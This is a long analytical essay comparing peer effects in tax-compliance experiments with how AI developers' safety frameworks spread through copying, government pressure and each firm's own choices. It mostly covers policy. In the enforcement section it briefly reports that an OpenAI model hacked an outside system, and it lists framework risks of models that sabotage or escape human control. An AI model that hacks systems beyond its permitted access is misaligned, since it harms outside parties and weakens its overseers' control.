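Field studies rarely show what people said to one another. In a laboratory, researchers can decide exactly what each participant learns about the others.

The experiment in *Tax Evasion and Social Interactions* involved 180 students in France, in groups of 15. All the students had the same income and knew the exact chance of an audit, so they could learn nothing about enforcement from the others' choices. After each decision, they saw how many of the others had underreported and how much the group had reported on average. They then chose again, for up to ten periods, until the average settled.

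The estimated response to that average depended heavily on the method. The simplest method gave about −3, as if participants strongly preferred to do the opposite of their group. But participants were influencing one another, which can distort such an estimate. When the researchers assumed that people reacted to the previous period's average, the estimate shrank to −0.8. When they modelled the mutual influence directly, it was −0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero.

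The fairness effect was limited to tax rates, as the others' audit rates made no clear difference.

The students also had no financial stake in one another's honesty, because their taxes went to a research fund. *Tax Evasion and Social Interactions* contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Bosco and Mittone, in which the taxes paid for a benefit the whole group shared. In that experiment, participants' compliance did depend on what the others reported. People may care more about whether others pay when they share the cost of something.

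Garcia, Opromolla and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Official and Unofficial Information on Tax Compliance*, found conformity among students at a Portuguese university who knew the audit rate. Some students could tell three partners what they had done in the previous round. When all three partners said they had evaded, a participant was 29% more likely to evade. The effect was larger for people who had just complied (40%) than for those who had just evaded (15%).

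Reports that all of a person's partners had complied had a weaker effect, if any. The paper's abstract says people who received such reports were more likely to comply, but its introduction says this effect was not statistically significant.

Another group of participants received an official figure instead, showing how much income everyone in the session had failed to report. A higher figure made people who had just evaded more likely to evade again, but made those who had just complied more likely to comply again. Garcia and colleagues infer that publishing such figures could help in a country where most people are honest and do harm where many evade.

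These results do not necessarily contradict the French ones, because an average across 14 strangers may have less influence than three partners who all say the same thing.

### News that made compliance worse

Alm, Bloomquist and McKee (2017), in *When You Know Your Neighbour Pays Taxes*, separated the decision to file a return from the decision about how much to report. The 212 participants, students and staff at a US university, were in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds they earned money by sorting digits, then decided whether to file. Those who filed chose how much income to report and faced a 30% or 40% chance of an audit. Those who did not file faced no audit, so someone who cared only about money would never have filed.

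The groups differed in the news they received after each round:

| News about the rest of the group | Rounds in which participants filed | Average share of tax owed that they paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 57% |
| How many had filed | 47% | 43% |
| Back taxes and fines from audits | 75% | 64% |
| Both | 51% | 45% |

People who learned how many of their neighbours had filed were less likely to file themselves. They filed more often after rounds in which more neighbours had filed, but not by enough to offset the effect of being told at all. Being told lowered the chance of filing by an estimated 22 percentage points, and learning that everyone else had filed raised it by only about 17.

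One possible explanation is that the news showed people how common it was not to file. In the average round of this treatment, fewer than half of the neighbours had filed. Participants who had been filing out of duty may have decided the duty was weaker than they had thought.

Fear of audits cannot easily explain why more participants filed after hearing audit news. Only people who filed could be audited, so a reminder of audits should have made filing less attractive to anyone who planned to cheat. Participants also knew the audit rate already. Fear of audits might, however, explain why those who filed reported more income after their neighbours had paid larger penalties.

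The participants also differed between treatments. Everyone who received only the filing news was a student, compared with half of those who received no news. Only about 30 people received the audit news alone. Alm and colleagues found no significant difference between students and staff, and they controlled for age and sex, but the gaps in the table may still partly reflect who was in each group.

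The experiment still shows that publicising how many people comply is risky. Doing so can help only if the number is higher than people expected, and in this case it was low. Alm and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in Belgium, France and the Netherlands, in which examples of widespread evasion reduced compliance but good examples did not increase it.

### Letters saying that most people pay

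Tax authorities have tried to use conformity by telling people who have not paid that most others have. The Austrian trial included such a message. According to Traxler, the agency sent 48,000 letters in six versions, with different combinations of a legal threat, an appeal to fairness and a statement of the actual level of compliance.

Most of the increase in registrations came from receiving any letter at all, probably because recipients realised that the agency had noticed them. Within 50 days, about 7% of the people who received a letter without a threat had registered, compared with 0.8% of those who received nothing. Adding a threat raised the registration rate by about one more percentage point. Traxler's *Can Moral Suasion Effectively Induce Compliance with the Law?* reports that appealing to fairness and telling people that most others paid had no significant effect.

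Alm and colleagues report that in this trial the news about other people increased compliance in communities where people were thought to evade a lot. Recipients there may have learned something they did not already believe.

Results from other countries are also mixed. Atzori and Pelligra (2024), in *Framed Norms*, review trials of social-norm messages and find successes, failures and ambiguous results. The successes include work by Hallsworth and colleagues on people who were late paying their taxes. The tax authority already knows what these people owe, so they can delay payment but cannot easily hide the debt. Blumenthal and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect.

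Atzori and Pelligra also ran their own experiment with 130 participants in the Netherlands. Each person earned money by adding numbers, read one message or none, and then declared their earnings for tax. Those who read no message hid an average of 34% of their earnings. Another group read that close to 60% of participants in an earlier study had declared the correct amount, and this group hid an average of 52%.

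The researchers suggest that 60% may have been lower than people expected. This is plausible, since participants who read no message guessed that about 65% of the people in the room had been honest. But another group read that close to 60% of participants had cheated and hid only 38%, though that message should have been even more discouraging. The result may be due to chance, since each group had about 25 people and the difference was only weakly significant.

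*Nudging for Tax Compliance*, a meta-analysis by Antinyan and Asatryan, combines the results of many studies. It finds that messages about enforcement increase compliance more than appeals to tax morale, which include messages about what other people do.

This agrees with the Austrian studies, where the clearest spillovers came from news about letters and inspections. These spillovers were large enough to matter to a tax authority, though those from plain letters mostly stayed within a few houses of the recipient. Researchers have much less evidence that people become honest simply because others are. The Norwegian tax shelter and the laboratory experiments show that taxpayers can also influence each other to pay less, and in some of the experiments bad examples had more effect than good ones.

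## The view that AI developers copy one another

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that other companies would find the document a useful inspiration. At a summit in the UK that November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "race to the top" in such policies, with companies and countries building on one another's ideas (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*).

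By 2025 Dario Amodei thought the plan had worked. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit", though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. Anthropic (2026), in a February review of the policy, made the narrower claim that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months.

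The dates fit the copying view better for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023, 90 days after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, almost eight months after Anthropic's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, more than half of the adopters announced their frameworks in 2025.

### Why a rival might follow

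Amodei has argued that if a company can be safe and stay competitive, other companies will follow, partly because of regulation, partly because of where people choose to work, and sometimes because of customers. For instance, a regulator could ask why other companies do less, and a researcher worried about bioweapons could turn down a job at a company with no plan for preventing them.

As in the tax models, not publishing a framework would hurt a company's reputation more as more of its rivals published theirs. Developers can also learn from one another. A company might expect strict safeguards to be ruinously expensive until it sees a rival use them and keep selling its models. Anthropic now reports that its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons came at a reasonable cost.

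Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives another reason for developers to act together: some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations have them. If one chatbot refuses to help make a pathogen but an equally capable one will help, an attacker will use the second. A developer's safeguards therefore achieve more once its rivals have them too. This gives developers a reason to follow others, but it also makes going first less attractive.

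Customers are probably the weakest of these influences. In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of annotated excerpts from a discussion among Anthropic's founders, Daniela Amodei reports that customers prefer Claude because it is safer, meaning that it invents fewer facts and is harder to trick into breaking its rules. The annotator doubts that Claude is safer in these ways. Even if it is, customers can notice these qualities, but a bank that buys a chatbot gains little from knowing that it will not help a stranger make a pathogen.

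Since February 2026, Anthropic has also had a written policy of following others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. In the linear model, this is a promise to have a positive b, but it applies only when Anthropic can find out what a competitor is doing.

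### What the first three frameworks share

If OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic, their documents should show some trace of it. The table compares the first versions of the three frameworks.

| | Anthropic (2023) | OpenAI (2023) | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Critical Capability Levels |
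| Main risks | Misuse, such as for biological or cyber attacks; models that replicate themselves | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyber attacks; automated AI research |
| When to test | After each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | After each sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning |
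| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium risk, no further development above high risk | Put release or development on hold, or add other protections |

All three frameworks follow the usual pattern of thresholds, tests and safeguards. That alone is weak evidence of copying, because anyone trying to manage a danger that grows with a model's abilities might come up with the same plan. Anthropic modelled its levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous pathogens, which its rivals could also have consulted.

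Shared arbitrary details are stronger evidence of copying than shared sensible choices, which developers could make independently. The frameworks have a few such details in common. All three developers schedule tests by effective compute, a measure of the computation behind a model that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both add a three-month interval. They also both design their tests to give a warning while a model is still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level, although nothing about the problem requires that particular margin.

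Other details are evidence against copying. OpenAI included persuasion, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not treat as a separate category. It also based its rules for release and further development on the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas the other two start from what a model can do and then say which safeguards it needs.

Readers noticed the resemblance at the time. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from December 2023, introduces the document as OpenAI's responsible scaling policy, "though they don't call it that". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison by the Oxford AI Governance Institute, which found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but generally do not refer to the wider literature on risk management. If each company had started from scratch, some would probably have begun with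 the methods that banks or nuclear plants already use. They mostly did not, which suggests a common source within the AI field.

### Whom the developers credit

The first footnote in Google DeepMind's safety framework cites Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework, a UK government document and a proposal by METR. The 2025 version cites Anthropic and OpenAI again. Someone at Google DeepMind had therefore read Anthropic's policy, and the company acknowledged this publicly.

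OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognises other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and encourages the rest of the industry to do something similar. Anthropic was then the only developer that had published one, but the quoted words link to METR's proposal, not to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI also describes its framework as a way of meeting voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy.

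OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 follows the same pattern. OpenAI says it draws on METR's proposal, international standards, frontier safety laws and "industry best practices". Those practices could include Anthropic's, but OpenAI doesn't name any rival as a source.

Anthropic credits METR too. When Anthropic published its first policy, METR was called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The policy said Anthropic had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Amodei told the UK summit that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested the idea. So Anthropic, the first company to adopt a framework, was following another organization, though not a competitor.

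### How a practice could travel

METR is the best-documented channel between the companies. It published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's policy appeared, and *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* mentions that METR had been consulting with several parties on such policies. Google DeepMind thanks METR for its expertise. METR has since written example frameworks. It also offers to support developers considering one and keeps an index, *Published company policies*, where a company can compare its rivals' documents.

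An adviser like METR can transmit a peer effect or act as a shared cause. In the American payroll-tax experiment, when one client received a visit, tax preparers spread its effect to their other clients. METR would have done the same if Anthropic's example helped it persuade OpenAI. If METR would have given OpenAI the same advice with the same success without that example, it was a shared cause.

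The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, provides a more direct link. In November 2024 it published a brief on the components of a safety framework, which Google DeepMind cited in the second version of its own framework. OpenAI says that it takes feedback from the Forum when it assesses risks. Such a forum makes copying easy, but it also lets companies draft a common position together, in which case none of them is copying another.

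Ideas also spread when staff move between developers. Amodei was a vice president of research at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Every framework depends on tests for dangerous capabilities. In the comments on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, someone who worked on the early tests recalls that the idea came from their own team at OpenAI in spring 2022, mainly from Beth Barnes and Jade Leung. Barnes then left and started what became METR, which went on to advise Anthropic. So part of what OpenAI supposedly learned from Anthropic may have begun at OpenAI, though the commenter is relying on memory and allows that the idea could have come from Anthropic.

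Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, claims in the same discussion that other companies almost immediately "cloned" Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models. The commenter knows of no such clone at OpenAI or anywhere else. Founders and former staff of rival companies can disagree about who copied whom even when they followed the events closely.

Employees also criticise other companies in public. Noam Brown of OpenAI has criticised Anthropic for using weak tests to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research. Such criticism concerns whether a company follows its framework. It could deter a developer from running careless tests if the developer publishes enough detail for a rival's staff to spot the problem.

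### Bioweapon classifiers

A costly safeguard that spread without any legal requirement would be a better test of imitation. One candidate is Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to using classifiers or similar tools for its more dangerous models. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025, and says it developed the classifiers to comply with its own framework. In its February 2026 review, it adds that "some companies" have since introduced similar bioweapon-related classifiers.

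If Anthropic's account is right, imitation has affected what companies do as well as what they publish. A classifier costs money to run and sometimes blocks a legitimate biologist, so a company is unlikely to install one just to look respectable. However, Anthropic does not name the other companies or say when they acted, so nobody can check from its account whether they acted after May 2025, let alone whether Anthropic's example influenced them.

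Another possible shared cause, unrelated to governments, is that models from several companies became dangerously good at biology at about the same time. OpenAI's 2023 framework already barred the release of any model whose risk remained above medium after safeguards, so a more capable model would have pushed OpenAI towards stronger filters whatever Anthropic did. A defender of the imitation view could reply that OpenAI had learned to make such rules from Anthropic. But then the classifiers would not be a separate case of copying, and the argument would again depend on what happened in 2023.

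### How much credit Anthropic can claim

Anthropic is judging its own influence, and it has an interest in the answer. A company that builds powerful models while warning about their dangers can justify itself partly by claiming that it makes its rivals safer. But in its February 2026 review, Anthropic concedes that its thresholds did not produce the wider agreement about AI risks that it had hoped for.

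Some outsiders agree with Anthropic's account. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, state that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* accuses the company of presenting its policy misleadingly, but calls the policy "likely a substantial catalyst" for others. The annotator of *Anthropic leadership conversation* gives Anthropic only "a little credit". These opinions make it less likely that Anthropic's claim is mere vanity, but neither Williams and Freund nor the critic reports what happened inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

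METR's role poses a harder problem. If it advised several companies, their documents could resemble one another in every detail, including the sixfold margin, without any developer copying another. Security standards offer a clear parallel. The research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights. Anthropic consulted its authors, and Google DeepMind based its security levels on RAND's. The two rivals' standards are related because both companies used the same outside source.

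The best reply is that a template does not publish itself. METR had already been talking to several parties, but no developer released a framework until Anthropic did, and OpenAI released one three months later. On this view METR supplied the content and Anthropic's example supplied the push. I[...]

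## The view that governments, not rivals, drive adoption

All twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list had signed the Seoul commitments, and nine published their frameworks only after the Seoul summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that had not signed, were not on the list. They could read Anthropic's policy as easily as Naver, which had signed, but they had not promised a framework to the governments hosting the summit.

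We would expect this if most developers published because officials asked them to, but it does not prove that they did, since a company that already planned a framework would have been happy to sign. Eight signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, were missing from the list, so a promise was not always enough to make a company publish.

Governments have pushed developers six times since 2023, at first with requests and later with laws.

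| Push | Who is covered | What they must do | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Seven companies, later sixteen | Test models, protect model weights, report on capabilities | No date | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the Code, write a framework | August 2025 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
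| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same group as in California | The same, and register with the state | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and board oversight | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

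### From requests to laws

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release, among other things. Their commitments did not include adopting a safety framework, but OpenAI presented its framework as a way of meeting them. That autumn the British government went further and asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit. Six did so in late October, about seven weeks before OpenAI's framework appeared.

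At the Seoul summit, companies promised for the first time to produce a safety framework by a fixed date. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without more safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The signatories included Naver, Samsung and G42, which were not among Anthropic's closest rivals. A summit that both attended explains more easily than competition why a Korean internet company would write the same kind of document as a San Francisco laboratory.

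The EU was the first to back the request with a lasting law. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one accepted way to meet the AI Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the Act and show that it does in some other way. The Code gives developers a stronger reason to have a framework than to publish one, because signatories give the full document to the EU's AI Office and need to publish a summary only where that helps to control the risk.

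The European threshold is also a tenth of the American one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that three models were above California's threshold and about fifteen more were above Europe's.

California leaves most of a framework's contents to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, after amendments that brought it into line with California's law.

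New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also adds a stronger incentive to comply than a fine, by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and requires outside evaluation. Lawmakers in California and New York had considered that requirement but dropped it.

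The White House accord came from an administration that opposes such laws. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while most other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The accord does not include publishing a framework, so it matters more for keeping frameworks than for adopting them.

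At first the accord had no dates. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They did not agree on when the auditors must finish.

### Documents written for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies kept their older frameworks. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

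The risks in each compliance document match the laws it was written for. Anthropic wrote its document for California, and the first version covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that sabotage or escape human control. OpenAI's document, written for California and the EU, also covers harmful manipulation. The EU Code requires signatories to assess that risk, but none of the American state bills that CSIS compared includes it.

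OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A year later, a document written for regulators included a closely related risk. The European code easily explains this change without the influence of a rival's example.

This is good evidence that laws shape what developers write, but weaker evidence that laws make them adopt frameworks, because both companies had published one in 2023, when no law required it. A better test would be a company that had no framework until a law required it to publish one. Such cases are scarce because these laws mostly cover developers that had already signed at Seoul.

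### Enforcement so far

California has been able to fine developers since January 2026 but does not appear to have done so. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply when an OpenAI model hacked an outside system. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but Duball reports that they accuse it of violating a different state law, on computer access.

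New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's registration portal opened in November, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Investigations under the EU's other technology laws have often taken more than a year, so a fine by December would have been unusually fast.

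Federal law still does not require a framework. President Trump issued an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. Congress has not agreed on a bill. California went further in September 2026 and adopted what the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

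The federal government has shown that it can hurt a developer without a new law. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The order did not depend on whether Anthropic had kept its framework. But companies that saw this happen may think it unwise to refuse a White House request, even one with no stated penalty. Microsoft and Amazon did refuse in September. Both attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but neither signed it.

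### How laws raise compliance without any copying

Tax offices get most of their compliance in much the same way. The IRS estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of income when employers report it and withhold the tax, and about 55% when no one else reports it. An office worker and a self-employed plumber can therefore differ greatly in how accurately they report their income, even if they are neighbors with the same friends and the same views about tax.

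Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested this directly in Denmark in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). They had the tax authority audit a random half of about 40,000 taxpayers. The audits uncovered hardly any evasion on income reported by third parties, but a good deal on self-reported income. Audited taxpayers declared more self-reported income the following year, and so did people who received letters threatening an audit.

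This account does not require people to watch their neighbours. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, reporting and audits raise p, the chance of detection, for everyone they cover. In the linear model, they raise each person's compliance directly, even if b, the response to other people, is zero.

A law that requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks has a great advantage over an income tax because anyone can see whether a company has obeyed. Suppose a framework costs $500,000 to write and publish, and the fine for not publishing one is $1 million. A company that doesn't publish is almost certain to be caught, so publishing is cheaper even for a company that thinks the document is pointless and has never looked at a rival's.

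Companies weigh the fines differently when deciding whether to follow their frameworks. The smallest company that California's law covers has just over $500 million in annual revenue, or nearly $10 million a week. If its framework requires a safeguard that would delay a product and cost it a week's revenue, a $1 million fine is too small to make it comply, even if it is certain to be caught, and in practice it would have a fair chance of not being caught. The European fine of €15 million or more would matter to such a company if it expected the Commission to find out.

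New York's power to bar unregistered developers from the state is far more threatening, but it enforces registration, which, like publication, is easy to check. The state laws should therefore lead more developers to adopt safety frameworks than to follow them honestly.

Legislators have tried to involve third parties who know more about what developers do. California protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. These employees are somewhat like an employer who reports wages, because they know what happened and the developer does not control what they report. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is less independent, and is more like a taxpayer's accountant than an employer.

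### Laws modelled on the companies' own frameworks

The main objection to the government view is that governments were copying the companies. California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. According to the think tank Brookings, much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do.

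Companies also took part in the drafting. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and in the same week Senator Scott Wiener added such a requirement to his bill, SB 53. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits a group of experts that the governor had convened.

Other companies pushed for weaker rules. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, and Andrews describes similar pressure in New York. The White House accord came mainly from industry. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it and circulated it before the lunch, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang helped gather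 support.

Anthropic's example may therefore have reached other developers through officials. If the Seoul commitments would not have existed without the first frameworks, Anthropic helped cause Naver's framework even if nobody at Naver had read Anthropic's. A defender of the copying view could fairly count this as influence.

A developer whose practices are written into law influences its rivals, but not in the way the tax models describe, because the rivals' legal duties do not depend on what that developer does next. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in February 2026, every other developer's duties under SB 53 stayed the same. Influence through law therefore does not set off the rounds of response that make up a social multiplier.

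Legislators took the duties in the California and New York laws largely from the companies, but they took the size threshold from the federal government. The duties apply to models above 10²⁶ operations, a figure that goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

CSIS calls the process "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on several texts at once. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. If CSIS is right, it may not be possible to say clearly whether governments or companies came first for the laws of 2025 and 2026.

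The laws also leave some room for ordinary imitation. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "industry consensus best practices" into its framework, so the developer has to look at what its rivals do. If the leading developers all weakened a safeguard, the consensus standard would weaken too, and another developer could follow them and still obey the law.

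Government pressure is least convincing as an explanation of the first framework. Anthropic had made promises to the White House before it published its policy in September 2023, but they did not include a framework and had no deadline. The company could have met them with a list of tests and a blog post.

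## The view that each developer goes its own way

When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, it had no rival's framework to copy, and no law required it to have one. Its reasons must have come largely from its founders and the researchers who advised them. A third explanation for the spread of safety frameworks is that every developer acts mainly for its own reasons. On this view, what a company promises and does depends on its leaders' beliefs, its products, its investors, its location and the problems it happens to run into. In the linear model, b would be close to zero and developers would differ only in x, their individual circumstances.

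The argument is strongest for compliance with a framework. Rivals and officials can see who has published one, but few outsiders learn whether a company delayed a model because a test was unfinished. The people who make that decision answer mostly to their own colleagues and investors.

### Developers without a framework

Several leading developers have not published a framework, despite their rivals' example and, in some cases, their own promise to do so. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Four had no published framework, and two of these, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had promised one at Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, names four more Seoul signatories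 that had not published theirs.

| Developer without a published framework | Country | Signed at Seoul | Institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | Yes | F |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | D− |
| Alibaba | China | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | No | F |
| 01.AI | China | Yes | Not graded |
| MiniMax | China | Yes | Not graded |
| Inflection | United States | Yes | Not graded |
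| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Yes | Not graded |

Five of the eight are Chinese, which suggests a shared cause more than five separate decisions. The Future of Life Institute says that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative. A company that expects its government to set the rules may see little point in writing its own.

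The view that each developer goes its own way fits the other hold-outs better. Mistral is subject to the EU's AI Act and signed its Code of Practice, yet it received the lowest overall score of the nine companies. According to the Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. However, Mistral may have given the EU's AI Office an unpublished framework, as the Code allows.

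The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 are both based in Abu Dhabi and signed at Seoul, but only G42 published a framework, with help from SaferAI. This may be the kind of accident that the individual view describes, where a company gets a framework partly because it found someone to help write it.

Business models may matter too. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot add a filter or withdraw the model, so it would struggle to keep many of the promises in a typical framework. But Meta and NVIDIA have also released open-weight models, and both have published frameworks.

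Companies facing similar pressures have also moved in opposite directions. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both are large American developers with the same main rivals. If anything, one might have expected the reverse, because Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and xAI signed its safety chapter. However, the overall grades cover much more than frameworks, and the summer edition added measures of military use and safety incidents, which may account for some of the change.

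### How much the frameworks promise

Companies that publish safety frameworks differ widely in how much they promise. SaferAI researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion might be whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept, or whether it says who can stop a release. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

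Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve documents.

| Part of the framework | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
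| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score just by copying what other companies already do. The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest, since a company can appoint a senior executive responsible for risk or have its internal auditors check the safety process without a scientific breakthrough. Anthropic describes such an executive in detail in a public document, but the median score on that criterion is zero. Seven of the twelve companies also score zero on internal audit.

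The companies also differ in what they do well and which risks they cover, and these differences look like different judgements by different people. xAI scores 22% on identifying risks, well above the median, but only 5% on treating them, the lowest of the twelve. Microsoft shows the opposite pattern, with 7% on identifying risks and 28% on treating them. Cohere explicitly rejects the risk of models acting or replicating on their own because it considers the research on that risk immature, while OpenAI divides the same risk into several categories and tracks them.

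The exact ranking depends on the method. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it considers conduct and research as well as written commitments. SaferAI also ranked G42's document third after helping to write it. But a different method probably wouldn't close a gap like the one between Anthropic and Cohere.

These scores don't measure whether a company follows its framework. xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* would also underrate a careful company that wrote down little of what it does.

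### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It breaks the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. For each question, a company received a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked.

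The average score across sixteen companies was 53%, but individual scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company did everything required. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

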